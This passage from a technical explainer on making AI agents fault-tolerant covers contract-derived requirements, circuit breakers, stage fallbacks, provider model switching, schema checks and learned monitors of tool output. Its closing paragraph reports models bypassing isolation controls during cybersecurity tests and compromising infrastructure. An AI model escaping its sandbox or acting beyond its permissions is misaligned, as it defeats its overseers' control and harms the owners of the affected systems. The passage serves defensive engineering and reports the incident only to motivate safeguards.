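The a_i are necessary because a neighbouring component guarantees nothing once its assumption fails. The quotient is the weakest requirement that guarantees the system's contract, so it allows every design that any other sufficient requirement would allow.

Suppose the support desk replaces the component that sends refund requests. The payment tool guarantees that each request is paid only once, provided that a retry carries the same request number as the original. The quotient requires the new component to reuse that number on retries, because the system's guarantee against paying twice depends on it. A task description such as "send the refund" omits this requirement.

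Damera and colleagues tested the method on a simulated warehouse robot that had to reach a dock while staying at least 0.40 m from a worker. Everything except the controller was fixed. The camera system assumed that the robot turned at no more than 0.8 radians per second while a person was in view, and the positioning system assumed no more than 1.0 radians per second during the two seconds before a stop. A requirement that stated only the robot's mission would omit both limits.

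The quotient also refers to the true distance to the worker, which the controller cannot see. The engineers therefore wrote a stricter requirement for the reported distance. It starts with the 0.40 m limit and adds 0.34 m for errors and tolerances, or 0.74 m, then allows for movement since the last observation. If the robot travels at 0.5 m/s, the worker approaches at up to 1.5 m/s, and 0.45 seconds pass between the observation and the next decision, the reported distance must be at least

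```
0.74 + 0.5 × 0.45 + 1.5 × 0.45 = 1.64 m
```

### The test harness and the robot

A test harness runs each candidate controller in 482 simulated scenarios. Stand-ins replace the neighbours and behave as badly as their contracts allow, for example by reporting the worker 0.30 m too far away in data that is 0.40 seconds old. The harness admits a candidate only if it meets the requirement in every scenario. Otherwise, it sends the language model the worst scenario for each broken condition, and the model can try again, up to six times. For comparison, Damera and colleagues also tested candidates against the mission-only requirement, with error-free stand-ins.

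The model, Qwen3.8 27B, never wrote a controller that the harness admitted. It then had to choose from 384 ready-made designs, so the study says more about the requirements and the harness than about generated code:

| | Derived requirement | Mission-only requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Designs admitted | 12 | 112 |
| Safe with neighbours at their limits | 12 | 24 |
| Unsafe | 0 | 88 |

The model's first choice under the mission-only requirement happened to be safe, as were 17 of 20 further choices. Damera and colleagues tested one of the three unsafe designs further. In 30 ordinary simulated episodes, it always stayed far enough from the worker, as did the design chosen under the derived requirement. The researchers then searched for conditions that pushed the neighbours to their limits. Under those conditions, the unsafe design came too close to the worker in 6 of 22 episodes, once within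 0.14 m. The design chosen under the derived requirement stayed more than 1.4 m away in all four of its episodes.

The positioning system showed the same problem more directly. A controller that turned too fast before stopping passed the mission-only harness in every scenario. In the full simulation, it stopped 0.26 m from the dock in all nine episodes and reported success, because its turn had broken the assumption behind the position estimate.

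The requirement also changes when a neighbouring component changes. In a smaller test with 288 designs, doubling the permitted age of the camera data reduced the number of safe designs from 24 to 12. The mission-only harness admitted the same 120 designs before and after. The stricter requirement for reported distances admitted 12 before and none after, so it can reject every safe design when the margins become large.

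Describing the neighbouring components' limits in plain English also led the model to a safe choice. That version also used a harness with imperfect neighbours, so the results do not show that a formal requirement works better than a careful description. They more clearly support testing a component against neighbours at the limits of their contracts.

### Where the derivation stops for free text

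The robot's contracts use numbers such as speeds and distances. Suppose instead that the missing component summarizes customers' emails for an agent that decides on refunds. The method can derive that the order number must exist and the amount must be at most $42. But the summary must also include everything that would change the agent's decision. The quotient can include this requirement, but ordinary code cannot check whether a summary meets it.

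The harness can move a reported position by the full 0.30 m that a contract allows, but it similarly can't find the worst permitted wording, because wording has no such scale. If the refund agent is itself a language model, nobody can list every phrasing that would mislead it, so its own assumptions are incomplete.

Contracts over whole runs are also limited when a violation depends on the meaning of the text. The unsafe runs that ContrAgent missed in R-Judge, a test of recorded agent behaviour, were of this kind. *Alignment Contracts* offers only best-effort protection for message content. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) requires a run to pass both checks in code and grading by a model against written criteria. It accepts any outcome from a stated class, which can include declining to answer or escalating, and counts an undecided verdict on a safety rule as a failure.

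The desk can still include the summary in its calculation for the whole chain if it has measured its checker's errors. If 2% of summaries omit something important and the checker passes 10% of those, 0.2% of all summaries are bad but pass. The desk can add that 0.2% to the other components' failure rates without assuming independence, as long as the checker was measured on summaries like the ones it now receives.

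## Keeping a failing tool or stage from stopping the agent

Adding up failure rates works only if a failing component spoils nothing except its own result. A tool that hangs can also hold up components that are working normally. Suppose the support desk's agent looks up orders through a tool that another company runs. The tool can fail in several ways:

| Failure | What the agent receives | What limits the damage |
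|---|---|---|
| Crash | An error or a lost connection | A separate process and a fallback |
| Delay | Nothing yet | A time limit and a circuit breaker |
| Well-formed but wrong result | An ordinary-looking order with the wrong price | A check on the content |

Ordinary code can detect a crash or a delay, so the main task in those cases is to keep the failure from spreading. A wrong result is harder to handle because nothing appears to have failed.

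### Time limits and separate processes

When a tool call exceeds its time limit, the program can treat the delay as a contract violation and use its fallback. The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools, recommends a time limit on every tool call.

A tool call that times out may still have taken effect. If a refund request times out after ten seconds, for example, the payment may already have gone through. The agent should therefore look up the refund before trying again, or retry with the original request number.

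Stopping the overdue work is easier if the tool runs in its own process. Most programming languages can't safely stop a thread at an arbitrary point, because doing so may leave shared data half-written, but the operating system can end a whole process and reclaim its memory. A separate process also contains crashes. If a program that converts PDF attachments has a memory fault, only the converter crashes, whereas the same fault in SOL would crash both of its loops because they share a process.

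A converter in its own process can still use up the machine's memory, so it also needs a resource quota. With a 1 GB limit on an 8 GB machine, an enormous attachment makes the converter fail but leaves the other 7 GB for other processes. Quotas can also limit processor time, disk space and network connections. If the quota is too low, the converter will also fail on legitimate large files.

Saving progress limits how much work a crash destroys. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) gives the example of a research agent that saves a checkpoint after each stage and can resume from its notes. The harness is the software that surrounds the model.

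### Circuit breakers

A time limit applies to one call, so an agent that keeps calling a dead tool waits for the full limit every time. A circuit breaker remembers earlier failures and stops the calls. *Circuit Breaker* (2014), an article on the software developer Martin Fowler's website, credits Michael Nygard's book *Release It!* with popularizing the idea. The breaker has three states:

1. **Closed:** calls go through, and the breaker counts failures. A success resets the count to zero.
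2. **Open:** once the count reaches a threshold, the breaker returns an error immediately without calling the tool.
3. **Half-open:** after a waiting period, the breaker lets a trial call through. If it succeeds, the breaker closes. If it fails, the breaker opens again and the waiting period restarts.

Suppose 30 emails arrive 20 seconds apart while the order tool is dead, and each lookup has a 10-second limit. Without a breaker, the agent spends 30 × 10 = 300 seconds waiting. Now add a breaker that opens after three failures and allows a trial once 120 seconds have passed since the last failure:

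| State of the breaker | Calls | Time spent waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Closed | 3 | 30 s |
| Open | 24 | Almost none |
| Half-open (at 180, 320 and 460 seconds) | 3 | 30 s |

The total falls to 60 seconds. A longer waiting period would save more time but delay the return to normal. If the tool recovers at 190 seconds, just after the first failed trial, the breaker still rejects the next six calls, which would have worked.

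Counting failures in a row can miss an unreliable tool. If every second call fails, each success resets the count and the breaker never opens. *Circuit Breaker* suggests using a failure rate instead, such as 50%, and Microsoft's *Circuit Breaker Pattern* describes counting failures within a set period. Not every error should count as a failure. A lost connection suggests that the tool is down, but "no such order" is a normal answer.

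Breakers also protect working tools. Suppose all the agent's tools share 20 threads, and five lookups a second go to the dead order tool. After four seconds, all 20 threads are waiting for it, so the agent cannot use any other tool. Giving the order tool its own small group of threads keeps the rest free for other tools, and the breaker can open as soon as that small group is full.

TChannel's *Circuit Breaking*, the documentation for a system that connects services, notes that large applications have dozens of dependencies, each of which will fail at some point. If 30 services are each available 99.9% of the time and fail independently, at least one is down for about 43 minutes a day, and so is any application that needs all 30 to work.

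The breaker only returns an error quickly, so the agent still needs a fallback. It might use yesterday's copy of the order to tell a customer when a parcel was sent, but it should postpone a refund until it can check the current record. The error message should also state that the tool is unavailable and when to try again. Otherwise the model may keep calling the tool, which still uses tokens even without the ten-second wait.

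### Fallbacks for each stage

The same approach can protect the parts of the agent itself. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, publishes design guidance that includes AWS's *AGENTREL05-BP01 Design modular, fault-tolerant agentic reasoning components*. It divides an agent's reasoning into five stages, each with declared inputs, outputs and error conditions. At the support desk, the stages and their fallbacks might be:

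| Stage | Normal operation | Fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Context retrieval | Find past emails with a similar meaning | Search for matching words, or continue without past emails |
| Prompt construction | Combine the email, past emails and instructions | Use a fixed template |
| Model inference | Draft a reply | Use another model, then staff |
| Output parsing | Extract the reply and any tool request | Retry once, then pass the email to staff |
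| Action selection | Decide whether to send the reply or call a tool | Take no action and alert staff |

AWS recommends switching a stage to its fallback automatically when its error rate rises, without waiting for the next call to fail. It also recommends logging which version of a stage contributed to each answer. The desk can then see in the log if the word search is gradually replacing the better search, even though customers are still getting replies.

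AWS distinguishes essential components from those that only improve quality, and warns against treating them as equally critical. Which group a component belongs to depends on the task. When an agent drafts an email reply, past emails only improve the reply, so the agent can continue without them. The refund policy is essential if the reply promises a refund. If the search for the policy fails, the retrieval stage must report the failure, because the model could treat an empty result as evidence that no restrictions apply.

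This vendor guidance recommends AWS's own products for most steps and reports no measurements of how much the design helps. If each of the five stages fails on 1% of requests, and any failure stops the agent, up to 5% of requests fail. Perfect fallbacks for context retrieval and model inference would reduce this to at most 3%. Real fallbacks will prevent fewer failures, particularly if they fail on the same requests as the stages they replace. Running the same model in another region, one of AWS's suggestions, helps during a regional outage but not when the model makes a mistake.

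### When a provider switches models

Some model providers offer their own fallback, but it may cover fewer failures than a developer expects. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a developer can ask the company's service to retry a request on another Claude model, using either Anthropic's recommended model or a list of up to three. Only a refusal by a safety classifier triggers the retry. If the first model is overloaded, has reached its rate limit or returns a server error, the caller gets the error, so the developer needs a separate fallback for those errors.

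When one model takes over from another, the response names the model that answered, records each attempt and marks the handoff. For about an hour afterwards, the service may send later requests in the same conversation straight to the second model. Those responses contain no handoff marker, because no model refused that time. Code that checks only for the marker would miss the switch, but the model's name and the record of attempts still show it.

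Developers must turn this feature on in Anthropic's API. *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that it is on by default in Anthropic's apps, where users see a notice and a label on the reply. The classifiers also check files and search results, so material the user did not write can trigger a switch.

At the support desk, a suspicious attachment could therefore change which model drafts the reply. Since the desk calibrated its semantic checker for the usual model, the program should read the model's name from each response and use the cutoff for that model, or send the reply to staff if the desk hasn't set one.

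### Wrong results that satisfy the schema

A provider's response identifies a change of model, but a tool that returns a wrong value usually doesn't flag the error. Under the Model Context Protocol's July 2026 specification, a tool may declare a JSON Schema for its output. If it does, the server that runs the tool must return structured results that fit the schema. The client, the program calling the tool, "should" validate those results but is not required to.

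Many tool results have no declared schema to check against. *MCP tool results · server-side field-emission survey*, an informal June 2026 survey of 22 open-source servers, found no declared schemas for the tools on GitHub's server. In another case, the developer had written a schema, but the surrounding code removed it before it reached the client. Version differences can also cause valid results to fail. A 2026 change to the Model Context Protocol allows structured results to be lists or single values, which older clients may reject.

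Even a checked schema leaves many errors undetected. The specification's example is a weather tool that returns a temperature, a description and a humidity percentage:

```
temperature:  any number
conditions:   any text
humidity:     any number
```

A humidity of −40 satisfies this schema. A range of 0 to 100 would exclude it, but yesterday's reading would still pass, and so would "503 Service Unavailable" in the `conditions` field. The protocol has a separate flag for tool errors, but it helps only if the server detects the error.

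*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) examines silent failures in a personal assistant that had been running since March 2026. The assistant had 4,286 unit tests and 827 other automatic checks, yet people looking at its output caught about 70% of the silent failures. In one incident, the assistant treated a saved error page as content and produced a confident but invented analysis.

Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Fail*, measured how well agents recover. Their benchmark, ToolMaze, has 400 tasks, and its test program replaces one or more tool results with a fixed fault. Some faults are explicit errors, while others are wrong values in a valid format. Temporary faults disappear when the agent tries again. The following figures show the share of tasks completed by two models from early 2026, with the standard prompt and with one that warned about faulty tools:

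| Fault | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | With warning | Gemini 3.1 Pro | With warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 76% | 71% | 69% |
| Temporary error | 49% | 76% | 60% | 65% |
| Permanent error | 27% | 40% | 30% | 43% |
| Temporary wrong value | 6% | 28% | 7% | 43% |
| Permanent wrong value | 6% | 25% | 9% | 34% |

The warning helped greatly with wrong values, but both models still completed far fewer tasks than they did without faults. The warning also did not identify which result was wrong.

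### Learning what a normal result looks like

Panthi and Abdelfattah (2026), in *Outcome Monitors*, built a program that points out the suspicious result. It learns conditions for each tool from records of runs without faults. Every condition must hold in all the samples, and each kind needs a minimum number of them:

| Learned condition | Evidence required | Example of a violation |
|---|---|---|
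| The result repeats part of the request | 2 matching samples | The agent requests order 1042 and gets order 1024 |
| A number is positive | 3 samples | A price of −$19.99 |
| A field has a small set of values | 4 samples with at most 8 different values | A currency of "N/A" |
| Two numbers have a fixed relation | 4 samples with at least 3 different values | The total is no longer the price plus $5 postage |

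The program also learns which fields are always present and what type each has. From 400 runs, it learned 15,041 conditions in under two seconds without calling a model. To keep test tasks from influencing their own conditions, Panthi and Abdelfattah split the tasks into five groups and learned the conditions for each group from the other four.

A rule learned from so little evidence can be too strict. If the desk's payment tool returns three positive amounts during the recorded runs, the monitor learns that amounts are always positive, and a legitimate credit of −$15 will later violate the rule.

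When a result violates a condition, the monitor passes it on unchanged and attaches a report. In simplified form, the agent might receive:

```
result:       order 1042, price -19.99
problem:      price should be positive
other tools:  get_price (again), get_price_backup
```

The list contains the original tool and any substitutes that ToolMaze's public data files give for it, if the agent has access to them. The agent can retry, switch, investigate further or ignore the report.

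Leaving the choice to the agent makes sense because the monitor detects only that a value looks unusual. It can't determine whether the task depends on that value, and blocking the credit of −$15 would stop legitimate work. Panthi and Abdelfattah also wanted to measure the agent's ability to recover, which they couldn't do if the monitor made the repair. But their argument does not extend to irreversible actions, which they did not test. A suspicious amount should still stop the desk from paying a refund.

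### Results and controls

Panthi and Abdelfattah tested the monitor on 80 of ToolMaze's difficult tasks, all with wrong values in a valid format. Both versions of the agent had a prompt that told them to check whether tool results made sense. They then tried other models and benchmarks:

| Test | Completed without reports | Completed with reports |
|---|---|---|
| ToolMaze, four DeepSeek and Qwen models | 35 of 320 (10.9%) | 90 of 320 (28.1%) |
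| ToolMaze, MiniMax M3 | 5 of 80 | 20 of 80 |
| Online shop, invalid order status | 6 of 50 | 20 of 50 |
| Online shop, totals that do not match | 35 of 50 | 35 of 50 |
| AppWorld, a set of simulated apps | 25 of 32 | 25 of 32 |

In the first row, the agent succeeded with reports in 62 cases where it had failed without them, and failed in seven where it had succeeded. Reports helped most when the fault usually stopped the agent from finishing. In the last two rows, most runs succeeded despite the fault, so there was less to gain. The monitor detected every fault in the AppWorld runs, but its reports did not change the total.

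A series of control experiments examined which part of the report helps. In the most informative one, two DeepSeek models attempted 57 tasks each, and the program attached the same general warning to every tool result. One version included the list of other tools and the other left it out:

| Report | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| None | 29 of 114 |
| Warning without the list | 30 of 114 |
| Warning with the list | 43 of 114 |

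The list therefore seems to matter more than the warning. Most of the improvement came from one model, which went from 12 tasks to 24, while the other went from 17 to 19. Every result in this experiment came with a warning, so the experiment doesn't directly show how removing the list would affect the monitor's more selective reports.

Replacing the warning's description of the specific problem with a general caution made no detectable difference, and neither did attaching the warning to the next normal result instead of the faulty one. These tests could reliably detect only effects of about 18 percentage points or more, so smaller benefits remain possible.

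Panthi and Abdelfattah also compared the reports with a second model that reviewed each tool call before it ran. Out of 160 runs, the agent completed 29 without help, 35 with the reviewer and 53 with the reports. The reviewer increased the cost by 498% and the reports by 7%. But the researchers had adapted the reviewer from another system, and it would have had difficulty catching wrong results because it checked each call before there was a result.

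Learning the conditions also reduced false alarms. An earlier version that checked only the schema caught 55% of faults and flagged 18% of good results, while the learned version caught about 80% of faults and flagged 1.39% of good results. If ten of 1,000 results are faulty, these rates imply about 178 false alarms for the schema check and 14 for the learned conditions. In a direct comparison on 80 tasks, agents completed 13 with neither detector, 21 with reports from the schema check, and 25 with reports from the learned version, but the difference between 21 and 25 could be due to chance.

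False alarms can cause harm even though they block nothing. On 114 runs without faults, agents completed 74 both with and without the monitor, but it turned five failures into successes and five successes into failures. The confidence interval allows for a loss of up to 5.26 percentage points on such tasks. At the low end of its own interval, the gain on faulty tasks is 11.25 points. If a share π of tasks has a fault, the monitor then helps overall only when

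```
π × 11.25 > (1 − π) × 5.26
```

which means that π must exceed about 32%. This is a pessimistic calculation, since the best estimate of the loss is zero. A company whose tools rarely fail would still need to measure the effect on its ordinary tasks.

### Faults outside the learned conditions

The tests above somewhat favour the monitor, because Panthi and Abdelfattah designed the shop and AppWorld faults so that it could detect them. Detection fell to about 46% in a harder test, which used faults based on Wu's incidents and written without access to the monitor's conditions. On one model, the monitor caught 25 of 30 faults in structured values but only 6 of 27 in which plausible text was wrong. It never detected text that had been cut short.

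The monitor did not increase the number of completed tasks in this test, because agents already completed about two-thirds of them despite the faults. The faults were still harmful in some runs. The researchers could trace the wrong value in 122 of the runs without reports, and in 27 of those it reached a later tool call or the final answer. The benchmark still marked 17 of those 27 runs as successful.

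None of these experiments used a live service, but Panthi and Abdelfattah ran the detector on recorded responses from 427 public tools. It flagged 0.80% of the responses, including at least one that was marked successful but contained a real error message. They did not verify every flag. The test involved no agent, so it did not measure recovery.

### Damage that isolation does not contain

Putting a tool in its own process does not protect data it shares with the rest of the agent. Suppose the order tool returns a wrong price and the agent saves it in its long-term notes. Restarting the tool does not remove the note, and tomorrow's run may rely on it. *Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) describes a related privacy risk, that an agent's memory can reveal sensitive information during a later task. Storing the source and time with each note lets the desk find and remove everything a faulty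 tool supplied.

Removing the note does not correct values the agent has already sent. If the agent emailed a customer the wrong price before the monitor detected a problem, a circuit breaker can only prevent further lookups. The desk needs a record of which messages used the tool's results so that it can send corrections. If an action cannot be corrected, the check has to happen before the agent takes it.

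Isolation also does not stop an agent from misusing access it legitimately has. Gertler and colleagues note that a correctly isolated process can still destroy files in its own workspace. They therefore separate sandboxing, which limits what a process can reach, from permissions, which determine what it may do there without asking. A refund tool confined to the payment service can still send $40 to the wrong customer, so it needs a rule that checks the recipient against the order.

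The boundary may fail if the agent looks for a way through it. Gertler and colleagues cite OpenAI's report that its models bypassed isolation controls during internal cybersecurity tests in July 2026 and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and systems belonging to others. The tests ran without the safeguards that OpenAI applies to its released products. Requiring approval for each tool call no longer restrains a process that has escaped, because it can act without those tools.
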